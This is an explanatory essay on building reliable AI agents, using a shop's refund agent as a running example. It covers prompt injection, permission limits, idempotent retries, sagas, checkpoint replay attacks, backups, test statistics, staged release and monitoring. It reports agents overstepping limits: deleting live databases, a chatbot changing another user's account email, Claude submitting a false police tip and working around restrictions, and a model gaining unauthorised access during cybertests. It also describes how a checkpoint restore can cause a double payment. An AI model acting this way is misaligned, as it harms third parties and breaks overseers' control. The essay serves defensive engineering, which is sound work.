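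Developers can train models to prioritize the user's instructions, or mark outside text as data. Both make attacks harder, but David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent them completely. David C's post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its authority tricks into using that authority for them. A developer should therefore assume that an attacker could control every tool the agent has, and work out the worst that could happen.

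Limits matter even if the agent's judgement is good, because an agent could handle ten thousand honest messages correctly and still obey one malicious one.

David C also passes on a rule from a discussion on X that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer may look up their own order and ask for a refund, but can't approve one. If applied strictly, the rule would stop an agent that has read a customer's message from paying refunds. If the shop lets it pay up to £100 anyway, the shop is in effect trusting every customer with up to £100 on their own order. Many shops could accept that, but none would let one customer claim a refund on another's order.

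An attacker may not need to disguise an instruction. 404 Media reported in *Hackers Asked Meta AI To Let Them In. It Worked* that hackers asked Meta's chatbot to change the email address on someone else's Instagram account, and the chatbot did. Code outside the model could have checked whether the requester controlled the account and refused the change, however persuasive the request.

### A permission set for the refund agent

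The shop could limit its agent as follows. The amounts are illustrative.

| Part of the job | What the agent may do | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Use its own account with each service, never a clerk's | The order, payment and email systems |
| Orders | Read the order linked to the customer's message, without card details, and change nothing | The order system |
| Refunds | Pay only to the original card, within 30 days of delivery, up to the price paid minus earlier refunds | The harness and the payment provider |
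| Caps | Pay up to £100 per refund and £500 a day. Anything more waits for a clerk | The harness |
| Email | Send one reply per request, to the address on the order | The harness, which fills in the address |
| Files and network | Use the three tools and nothing else | The sandbox |
| Credentials | Have the harness make calls with keys that the model never receives and that expire when the request closes | The harness |
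| Testing | Work with invented orders and the payment provider's test mode | Separate accounts |

Staff also need a way to stop the agent without going through the model. A manager who can disable the agent's accounts from a phone, for example, doesn't have to rely on the agent to follow a message telling it to stop.

Suppose hidden text in a message about order 1182 leads the agent to try to refund £90 on order 2075 and email a customer list to a stranger. The refund fails because order 2075 isn't linked to the message. The email can't reach the stranger because the model doesn't choose the address, and it can't contain the list because the agent can read only one order.

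The harness can enforce most of these limits because the agent can act only through it. But a coding agent that can run any command might find a key and contact the payment provider directly, so the provider would have to enforce the refund limits itself.

### Is this just ordinary access control?

A sceptic could argue that agents need no new engineering discipline because these incidents came from ordinary mistakes. Replit had connected a development tool to live data. Yue had tested the agent only on a small inbox before letting it delete email from a much larger one. PocketOS had a token with excessive permissions in a readable file, and its backups were on the volume they were meant to protect. If one request can delete a company's live database, somebody will eventually send it. In each case, a careless employee or a faulty script could have caused the same loss, and the remedies are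 already standard security practice.

In a statement to the *Financial Times*, quoted by Gizmodo, Amazon called the disruption involving its coding tool Kiro "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" and said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon may have been less sure internally. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a wider "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI later disappeared from the document.

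The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing frameworks, since AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. A company that treats agents as a separate specialty may buy new monitoring products without revoking its old access tokens.

The sceptic is largely right about these incidents, because narrower access would have prevented the Replit, OpenClaw and PocketOS deletions even if the models had behaved the same way. But agents make old weaknesses more urgent, because an agent that meets an obstacle may search for a way round it and find a forgotten token that no employee would have looked for.

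The argument is weaker when the agent's job requires the permission it misuses. An agent that tidies a folder needs permission to delete files there, and that permission covers both unwanted files and the only copy of a live system's passwords. Rashidi notes that access controls determine whether a type of action is allowed, not whether anyone wants a particular action at that moment. None of the access-control papers in the survey dealt with overeager actions.

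The shop's daily limit restricts how much it can lose on refunds in one day, but it doesn't prevent incorrect refunds. If the agent mistook a scratch for a crack and refunded £40, the refund would pass every limit in the permission set. Twelve such mistakes a day would total £480, just inside the daily limit, and about £175,000 over a year.

The shop could add more rules, but they would only approximate what it wants. A limit of one refund per customer per year, for instance, would stop some fraud but would also deny a second refund to an honest customer who received two broken lamps.

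An agent needs correct permissions, as any program does, but it also needs the kinds of control used to manage staff. Clerks, like agents, sometimes pay undeserved refunds, and shops deal with this through training and spot checks. Engineers don't normally need such measures for a program whose permissions are correct. The agencies that recommend existing frameworks also warn that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents.

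Even basic questions about agents' identity remain open. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NCCoE, a US government cybersecurity centre, asks how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should last beyond a single task. The centre was still asking for comments when it last updated the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

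### What the limits cost

Every limit also blocks some useful work. With only three tools, the refund agent can't look at a courier's website to check a disputed delivery date. If 5% of 10,000 refunds exceed the cap and a clerk spends two minutes checking each, the shop pays for about 17 hours of work, or $333 at $20 an hour. That is a reasonable price for checking the largest refunds, but a cap low enough to send most refunds to a clerk would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

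The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice might rule out the refund agent, which moves money and reads customers' details. Isolation can also slow an agent down. Rashidi cites IsolateGPT, a system that added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries tested.

Permissions need upkeep as well. A £100 cap that suits a shop selling £40 lamps will leave the clerk with too many requests once the shop starts selling £150 ones. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network rules block Codex or require approval, and adjusts the settings where needed. A small shop may have nobody to do this, in which case its rules will gradually stop fitting its work.

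Users who are blocked too often tend to loosen the rules, as many Claude Code users did by allowing any Python program. Rashidi cites a finding that agent products often make people choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its requests, which pushes impatient users towards unrestricted access. A large company can prevent this with settings that only administrators can change. Yue was the administrator of the computer that ran OpenClaw, so nobody else could refuse the extra access.

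Temporary exceptions are less risky if they expire automatically. If the shop raises the agent's daily limit to £2,000 for a product recall, the harness can restore the £500 limit when the recall ends, even if the manager forgets to.

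## Retries, rollback and repair

A daily cap keeps the shop's losses small, but it doesn't correct the refunds that went wrong or finish the jobs that stopped halfway. In ordinary software, engineers usually have the program retry a failed step or undo its changes. Retrying works if the second attempt is the same as the first, and undoing works if the program can reach everything the first attempt changed. But an agent may make a different request the second time, and no program can remove an email from a customer's inbox.

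### Transactions, idempotent operations and sagas

A database transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or none do. If a program crashes while moving stock between two warehouses, after subtracting it from the first, the database cancels the subtraction. It can do this because it controls both stock counts. The refund agent's job involves an order system, a payment provider and an email service, and none of them can cancel what the others have done.

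An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Marking order 1182 as "refunded" is idempotent, but adding £40 to a customer's balance is not. (Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for actions that change nothing.) If an idempotent operation may have failed, a program can simply repeat it.

For long jobs that a single transaction can't cover, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987. A saga divides the job into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect by itself, and pairs every step with a compensating one, C₁ to Cₙ. If step j fails, the software compensates for the finished steps in reverse order:

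T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, (Tⱼ fails), Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the shop replaces a broken lamp. T₁ reserves a new lamp, T₂ books a courier and T₃ emails the customer. If the courier has no vans available, the compensating step C₁ releases the lamp. The email comes last because no later step can fully compensate for it.

Unlike a transaction, a saga doesn't hide unfinished work, so a lamp reserved for one customer's order may appear out of stock to another before the order is complete. The software also has to detect when a step has failed. If the courier accepted the booking but its reply never arrived, the software may treat the booking as failed and release the lamp while a van is still on its way to collect it.

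### A refund paid twice

A lost reply can also cost the shop money. Suppose a customer paid £135 for order 1190, three lamps at £40 each plus £15 postage, and one lamp arrived cracked. The agent calls the refund tool for £40 and the provider pays, but the reply gets lost. The harness records only a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived.

A fixed program can safely retry a £40 payment by using an idempotency key, a label that identifies the request. It resends the request with the same key. The provider finds the key in its records and returns the original result without paying again.

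With an agent, the second attempt can go differently:

1. The harness adds the timeout to the context, and the model decides afresh what to do.
2. This time it includes a third of the postage and emits a call for £45.
3. The harness treats this as a new call and gives it a new key.
4. The provider has no record of that key, so it pays.

The customer now has £85 for one broken lamp. A rule that limits refunds to the price of the order wouldn't prevent this, because the order cost £135. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't reliably prevent it either, because an agent's output can still vary between runs.

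The repair is to have the harness create the key from facts that stay the same however the model words its request:

1. The model emits a call to refund £40, without a key.
2. The harness builds the key from the order and the purpose, for example "order 1190, complaint 58, refund". It leaves out the amount, which the model may change.
3. It looks for this key in its own record. If there is no entry, it writes one containing the key, the £40 and the status "started". The lookup and the new entry form one transaction, so two copies of the agent can't both find the record empty.
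4. It sends the request to the provider with the key.
5. If a reply arrives, the harness updates the status. If not, the status stays "started".
6. If the model then emits a call for £45 on the same complaint, the harness finds the entry and doesn't send the new request. It resends the original £40 one and gives the model the provider's answer.

The harness has to record a payment before making it. If it recorded the payment afterwards, it could crash in between, restart with no record of the payment and pay again.

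The shop still has to decide what counts as the same refund. A customer who writes twice about one lamp may create two complaints, and so two keys. A key based only on the order would prevent that, but would also block a refund if a second lamp broke. The shop could send any second refund on an order, including a £5 correction for postage, to a clerk.

Some services don't accept idempotency keys. If the email service doesn't, the harness has to risk sending a message twice or not at all. It can retry a confirmation, because a second copy does little harm. When a payment times out, it is safer to stop and have a clerk check the account. If 0.5% of 10,000 refunds time out, the clerk has 50 accounts to check, which costs about $33 at two minutes each and $20 an hour. A small shop might reasonably do this for every timeout and never let the agent retry a payment.

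### Returning an agent to a checkpoint

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation and working state that an operator can restore after a crash or a mistake. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's context but doesn't undo changes in other systems, so the model may resume with no record of earlier actions, such as a refund that a shop has already paid.

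*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how someone could exploit this. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference number and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again with a new reference number. Bob has now received $1,000, and both payments look legitimate in the bank's records.

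The researchers tested this on Claude Code, with Qwen3-32B as the model and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without checkpoints. This was a small test of one model, but the researchers also found user reports of related faults in all 12 frameworks they surveyed, such as CrewAI resending emails and n8n repeating charges. These reports don't show how common the faults are.

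A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to the point when it received the token and tells it to delete Bob's data. In the researchers' test, this attack worked both times against a server that checked only whether the token was genuine. A server that kept a list of used tokens refused the reused token.

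Their proposed defence, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools. For each irreversible call it records the tool, the inputs, the part of the agent's history that the call belongs to and details of the computing environment. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with this log, ignoring details such as reference numbers that normally change between runs:

- If the new call has the same intent as an old one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply and doesn't run the call.
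- If the intent differs, for example because the amount or recipient has changed, it blocks the call and shows the agent the old entry. To go ahead, the agent needs an explicit new branch of the history.
- If the agent is about to reuse a spent credential, it warns the agent first.

On order 1190, the defence would block the change from £40 to £45. Whether the customer gets paid twice then depends on who can open a new branch, and the shop would want that to be a clerk. Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested the attacks but hadn't yet built the defence, and the model that does the comparing could make mistakes. A key created by the harness is more predictable than a model's comparison, but somebody has to set it up for each tool. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since provided a working repair of the same general kind, added to the software that saves the checkpoints.

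An agent that rolls back should remember what it learned from the failed attempt. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) restored both the environment and the agent's context but kept a separate memory of lessons from the failed attempt. This raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on benchmarks whose environments can be fully restored. Their system treats observations that depended on the undone actions as history that the agent must check again. The agent should still treat a refund that has gone out as a current fact, because the restore doesn't reverse it.

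### Who writes the undo step

SagaLLM and STRATUS both build recovery into the agent's work, but they get their undo steps in different ways.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga pattern to jobs that several agents share. In its main example, agents book flights, hotels and trains for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. The workflow pairs each booking with a cancellation before any booking starts. If a hotel is full, the system cancels the earlier bookings, replans the affected part of the trip and asks the user to approve the new plan. Kang and colleagues describe these compensating steps as model-generated, so a mistake in one might go unnoticed until the system needs it.

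In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four language models on four scheduling puzzles. In one puzzle, a traffic alert at 1:00 pm disrupts the drive to a wedding. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver, Pat, set off for the airport just after 1:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of finished actions to prevent this kind of error. The paper reports that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, but it also calls the schedule from OpenAI's o1 feasible. The experiments didn't make or cancel any real bookings, and the paper gives no success rates, so it is better evidence for keeping a log than for how well the compensation works.

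Kang and colleagues later tried a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensating steps as a safety check on simulated customer-service tasks. In their results, average reward rose in only 7 of 18 combinations of model and business, and on retail tasks it fell for five of the six models.

STRATUS, by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, repairs faults in cloud systems. Nobody writes its undo steps for each job. The software records the state of whatever it is about to change, and a separate undo agent mechanically restores those states, most recent first. To decide when to do this, STRATUS scores the severity of the fault before and after each attempted repair:

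μ = w₁·A + w₂·V + w₃·L

A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each counts. If μ has risen by the end of the attempt, or the system has crashed, the undo agent runs, so every attempt ends with the system no worse than before. In one example, an upgrade with a faulty software image raises μ from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

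This guarantee requires every undo to be exact, so STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. Only one of its agents can make changes at a time, and an attempt can't exceed 20 commands. The guarantee also covers only the end of each attempt, so anyone who uses the service while μ is at 30 still gets the worse version.

Chen and colleagues measured what the undo step adds by removing it. On 13 repair problems, with GPT-4o as the model, they got these results:

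| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying from the state left by a failed repair was slower than a single attempt and hardly more successful. A difference of six problems is hard to dismiss, even in a sample of only 13. The results on a second benchmark are less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems there, but in eight it relied on restarting the affected components, which made the simulated faults disappear, whereas real faults often come back.

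The refund agent could also record a state before changing it, but it has nothing like μ, because no alert goes off when the shop pays a customer who wasn't owed anything.

### Delaying what can't be undone

An irreversible action can often wait. Until it takes effect, it is only an entry in a queue, and the shop can delete it. There are several ways to arrange this:

- **Drafts.** The harness holds each email for a while before sending it. It can also wait until the provider confirms the refund, so that no customer hears about a payment that failed.
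- **Staging.** The agent edits a copy of the product catalogue, and the shop publishes all the changes together after checking them. A pull request does the same for code.
- **Soft deletion.** The system hides a deleted record and erases it only after, say, 30 days. STRATUS similarly moves a file to a backup volume when an agent tries to delete it.
- **A waiting period.** Refunds approved today go out tomorrow evening.

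A delay helps only if someone or something finds the error in time. Suppose half of all wrong refunds are discovered within three days, half of the remainder in the next three, and so on. A one-day hold then catches about 21% of them (1 − 0.5^(1/3)), and a five-day hold about 69%. A customer who received too much money may never mention it, but the shop can catch more errors by comparing many refunds at once during the hold. A nightly program could look for two refunds on the same complaint, or for a daily total five times higher than usual.

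In the earlier example of 10,000 refunds, ten errors cost $200 each because the shop couldn't recover the money. If a one-day hold catches 21% of those errors and each then costs $5 to fix, the hold saves about $400. That is much less than the earlier estimate of $1,755, which assumed that a measure such as a hold would make 99% of errors recoverable. If 2% of customers write to ask where their money is, answering them costs about $133. The hold is still worth having, though it also inconveniences customers who wait without complaining.

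Waiting can also do harm. A request to stop a parcel is useless after the van has left, and a shop that soft-deletes customer records keeps data that a customer may have asked it to erase.

### Backups the agent can't reach

If an agent's credentials can delete the backups as well as the data, one mistake can destroy both. PocketOS's own backups were on the volume that its agent deleted. *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026), by the data-storage company Snowflake, argues that an agent needs broad permissions to do useful work, so backups in the same account and under the same roles aren't a sufficient last resort. Snowflake sells write-once backups that no user or agent, including the account's administrator, can change or delete. It therefore has an interest in the argument, but the PocketOS case supports it.

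A small shop can keep thirty nightly copies of a 50-gigabyte database, or 1.5 terabytes, for $30 a month at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte. A television production with 200 terabytes of material would pay $4,000 a month for one extra copy. Write-once copies also preserve any mistakes and private data they contain, and a nightly copy can be missing almost a day's work.

In October 2026, the television production *The Challenge Sverige* lost a finished season after a backup failed, and initial reports blamed an AI agent. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised a story in the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose sources claimed that the production company had let an agent into the server and that it had deleted the edited season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it didn't know of any AI involvement. Tom's Hardware ran the story under a headline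 about an unsupervised agent, although the article included TV4's statement.

Five days after the first story, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's own investigation had found that a person deleted the season by mistake and no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, so the season could be recut, but the launch moved from November to 2027. Unless *Aftonbladet*'s sources produce more evidence, this shouldn't count as an agent incident. It is still a useful warning about backups, because a failed backup can't restore what a person or an agent deletes.

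A company can check whether its backups work by restoring one before it needs to. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers of self-updating agents likewise test the whole recovery procedure, including tool versions and stored data, rather than rely on an instruction to bring back an old prompt.

### How often recovery works

Researchers have paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 provided any mechanism for rolling back decisions that the stored information had affected. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it took. The 27 cover different kinds of rollback, and fewer still undo effects on outside systems.

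The 27 works make up about 6% of the sample. The survey covers research literature, so this share isn't an estimate for commercial products. The researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so a less targeted search would probably have found a smaller share.

A company shouldn't assume that an agent's "restore" button will work. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in agent harnesses and similar software. The feature fully recovered the run in 19 cases, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in ten. Returning to a checkpoint fully worked in one of 27 reports, and rollback in one of 15. Some rollbacks also discarded the user's own work. People are more likely to post about a failure than about a smooth recovery, so the true success rates are probably higher.

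*UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery more directly, with 36 business workflows and 36 faults that occur at different points around a change to an outside system. It scores an agent's ability to recover and its ability to do the job separately.

### What no mechanism can repair

Once a stranger has seen a customer's address, a rollback can't undo the disclosure. If the shop pays the wrong person and they refuse to return the money, a compensating step can only pay the right person as well. It also can't give customers back the time they spent dealing with a mistake.

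Many errors never trigger a repair. Retries begin when a call appears to have failed, and STRATUS starts undoing its actions when the severity score rises. Neither happens when the agent mistakes a scratch for a crack and issues a £40 refund.

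## Testing, release and monitoring

Some errors, such as an undeserved refund, don't prompt anyone to correct them. Engineers look for these errors in tests before release and in records of the agent's work afterwards.

### What a passed test shows

Programmers normally assume that a test that passes will keep passing until the code or something it depends on changes. For example, an engineer who has checked that the shop's nightly script refuses a refund on day 31 doesn't need to check again the next morning.

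Even when an agent passes a test repeatedly, the results only give an estimate of how often it succeeds. That estimate applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and requests. It can go out of date without anyone changing the code, for example when the provider replaces the model, a manager rewords the refund policy or customers start describing damage differently.

Newer models aren't always more reliable. Princeton researchers found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on the GAIA tasks, but no more reliable. The same group's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to a US government standards body, recommends re-testing agents at regular intervals, because an update can change an agent's reliability in ways that accuracy scores don't show. A business can often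 stay on one model version, but only until the provider retires it.

The harness is ordinary software, so an engineer can test the £100 cap by trying to pay £101, and the result holds whatever the model generates. Each limit the shop moves from the prompt into the harness reduces what it has to test statistically.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

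(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Twenty clean runs are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of passing all 20. A tester would need about 300,000 clean runs to show 99.999% reliability, the level that Princeton University suggests some unattended work may need.

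If one of n runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs. The tester should choose n beforehand, because even a poor agent will eventually produce a long streak of successes if testing continues until one appears. When comparing two versions, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 runs of each.

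At an assumed 20 cents per run, 30,000 runs cost $6,000. In the earlier example, a wrong refund cost $24.50 on average. Over 10,000 refunds, an agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 would make nine more errors than one that fails 1 time in 10,000. Those errors would cost about $220, so the shop has little reason to pay for the larger test. A company whose agent can delete a live database has more reason to, though removing the permission would usually be cheaper.

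### When the tests don't resemble real use

The 3/n bound holds only if the test requests come from the same mix as the real ones. Suppose 2% of real requests involve a discount code and the agent gets half of those wrong, so its true failure rate is at least 1%. If the test set has no discounted orders, the agent could pass all 30,000 runs, and the shop would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 100 or more.

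To estimate an agent's overall failure rate, it is usually better to test more distinct requests than to repeat the same ones, because agents' failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. A tester who runs 100 requests 300 times each has 30,000 runs but still only 100 requests. If those 100 were a random sample of real requests and every run succeeded, the agent could still fail every time on about 3% of real requests.

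The bound also doesn't help predict how often attackers will make the agent fail. A thief who finds the one message in 30,000 that makes the agent overpay can send it every day, even if an honest customer might never write it.

### Designing the tests

The shop could start with tests like these:

| Test | What the tester sets up | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same request about a cracked lamp, ten times | It pays £40 every time |
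| Rewording | The same complaint as one angry line and as a long, polite story | It pays £40 for both |
| Tool failure | The payment goes through but the provider's reply never arrives | The customer receives £40 once |
| Changed data | The order system gives the price as 4,000 pence | It pays £40 |
| No permitted solution | The lamp arrived 45 days ago and the customer insists on a refund | It pays nothing and refuses or passes the request to a clerk |

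The tester should score side effects as well as task success by comparing all the shop's records before and after each run. An agent that pays the right £40 but also emails the customer's address to a stranger should fail the test, even though it completed the task. Researchers at Princeton University recommend measuring both how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm each breach does. Otherwise, ten clumsy emails would count the same as ten payments to the wrong person. Test prompts should also leave out any limits that real users wouldn't state, since stating them can make an agent look safer than it is.

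A faulty test can make an agent look better or worse than it is. When Princeton audited its own setup for GAIA, it found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to a website that published them. But a missing software component had also made agents fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet. The shop should keep its expected results where the agent can't read them, and have a person review some of the passes as well as the failures.

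### Cases that flip between allow and block

Repeated runs can also expose an unclear policy. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe testing the automated reviewer in Cursor, a coding tool. (OpenAI's reviewer for Codex has the same name.) They began with about 12 hours of work sessions by Cursor's own developers, removed duplicates of common actions and ended up with 6,122 labelled examples. Because dangerous actions were too rare in these sessions, they added invented ones, such as an agent reading secrets or changing live data. They ran the tests through the same software as the finished product, so the tests also covered failures such as a decision the software couldn't read.

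Gomes and McPeak then looked for cases where the reviewer's decision changed from run to run. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually took this as a sign that the policy or prompt was underspecified, and tightened it.

Ten runs are enough to find a case this unstable, because all ten would agree less than 1% of the time. But about 60% of the time, ten runs would miss a case that goes the other way once in 20 runs.

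The shop could use the same method on its refund policy. If the agent refunds a scratched lamp in six runs out of ten, the manager has to decide whether scratches count as damage, rewrite the policy and run the case again. Consistency also benefits customers, because two people with the same scratch should get the same answer. Princeton University gives a similar example, in which an airline's agent approves a refund on three of five identical attempts, and considers the inconsistency both a security weakness and a legal risk.

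This method misses cases that the model gets wrong every time. The reviewer's error rate on Cursor's examples also isn't a direct measure of its error rate in real use, because removing duplicates made common actions rarer in the test than in ordinary work. A new policy can make old labels wrong, so Gomes and McPeak had to revise the test set whenever they changed the categories of behaviour the reviewer should recognise.

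### Tests that affect real people

The easiest way to make a test realistic is to connect the agent to real systems, but then its mistakes can affect those systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data or exploited a basic software flaw. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

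Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a form to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The form, sent on July 18, indicated that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic took more than two months to detect and report the tip, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7.

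The false tip did little harm because the site treated it as spam, but testers can't count on that. Nobody can know in advance what a form on a random page will do, so a harness for this kind of test should block all submissions.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Tests with no permitted solution, like the request about the 45-day-old lamp, check for this directly.

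A more serious case occurred when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. That failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, because the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off and its task was to break into something.

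The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in these tests, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

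Isolation makes tests safer but less like real use. The shop can test its agent with invented orders and the payment provider's test mode, but invented customers may not send the blurred photos and half-finished complaints that real customers send. So some failures will appear only after release, and the shop has to limit the damage they can do.

### Releasing the refund agent in stages

Princeton University recommends that companies set reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it leaves the sandbox, with stricter ones for agents that handle money. It doesn't suggest numbers for a case like the shop's, so the thresholds below are illustrative. They are based on the 3/n rule, by which 300 correct decisions in a row put the error rate below about 1%.

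| Stage | What the agent may do | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | Propose refunds, all of which a clerk decides | 300 proposals in a row are correct | It proposes paying the wrong customer |
| Small refunds | Pay up to £50 per refund and £200 a day, and propose larger refunds | 300 payments in a row and 300 proposals for £50 to £100 are correct | It pays the wrong customer once, or makes two errors in 100 payments |
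| Larger refunds | Pay up to £100 per refund and £500 a day | The shop has separate evidence for a higher cap | A check of one payment in five finds either problem |

In the suggestions stage, the clerk should decide each case before seeing the agent's proposal. Otherwise, agreement may show only that the clerk accepted the proposal. The shop also has to count the agent's proposals as they were before any correction. Researchers at Princeton University note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work, so good results from the clerk and agent together don't justify letting the agent make payments alone.

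Once the agent starts paying small refunds, a clerk checks every payment the next morning. Success with small refunds is weak evidence that the agent will handle larger ones well, since those may involve several items and attract more fraud. So during this stage the agent still proposes refunds of £50 to £100, and the clerk decides whether to pay them.

At £200 a day, the agent can refund five £40 lamps, so 300 refunds would take about two months and 30,000 would take more than 16 years. A small shop therefore can't show from its own refunds that the agent fails less than once in 10,000, and has to rely on the caps to keep its losses small.

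The conditions will sometimes hold back a good agent. An agent that gets 0.1% of refunds wrong has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300. The shop could instead allow up to one error in 475 refunds, which gives roughly the same 1% bound if it chooses this rule before seeing the results.

The condition for going back works fairly well in this example. An agent with a 0.1% error rate would make two or more errors in about one of every 200 batches of 100 refunds. If the error rate rose to 3%, about 80% of batches would have two or more errors. A manager may be tempted to explain away two bad refunds if the agent has been saving the clerk time for months, so it helps if the harness lowers the cap automatically as soon as the clerk records the second one.

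A new model version should start by only suggesting actions, as the old one did. The shop can let the old version keep handling payments while the new one makes suggestions on the same requests, and switch only when the new version meets the conditions.

### Records, alerts and a stop control

After release, the company running an agent needs a record of everything the agent does. Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but not what the user had asked for. OpenAI also logs users' prompts to Codex, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and network connections allowed or blocked. When a security alert involves Codex, another agent reads these logs and prepares an analysis. The security team then decides whether the agent's activity was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something more serious.

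For each refund, the shop's record should contain the customer's message and photo, the policy in force that day, the model version, every tool call and its result, and the name of any clerk who approved something. The harness should store the record where the agent can't edit it. Because the record will hold customers' personal data, the shop has to decide how long to keep it. A shop that deleted everything after 30 days couldn't have investigated a false tip that came to light 81 days later.

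An agent's errors can go unnoticed even when they are recorded. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, a fourth case, from January, turned up in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

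The shop can also set alerts on effects, such as the number of refunds per hour or the total paid to one customer. These quickly catch an agent that pays the same person 20 times. Slow changes are harder to notice. Suppose the shop gets 100 complaints a week, normally refunds 60 of them, and sets an alert at 75 refunds. If the agent starts giving refunds for scratches and the average rises to 70, the alert will go off in only about one week in six. The clerk's random checks are more likely to reveal the change.

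When an alert is serious, staff can use a stop control outside the agent. It should first revoke the agent's payment and email credentials, so that calls the model has already generated fail, and then shut down every running copy. The clerk can use the record to find unfinished work, such as a refund that went out without an email. Some stops have to be automatic, because nobody can react in time to an agent as fast as the one that deleted 48,218 files. The shop's harness could suspend payments after five refunds in a minute and let a manager resume them.

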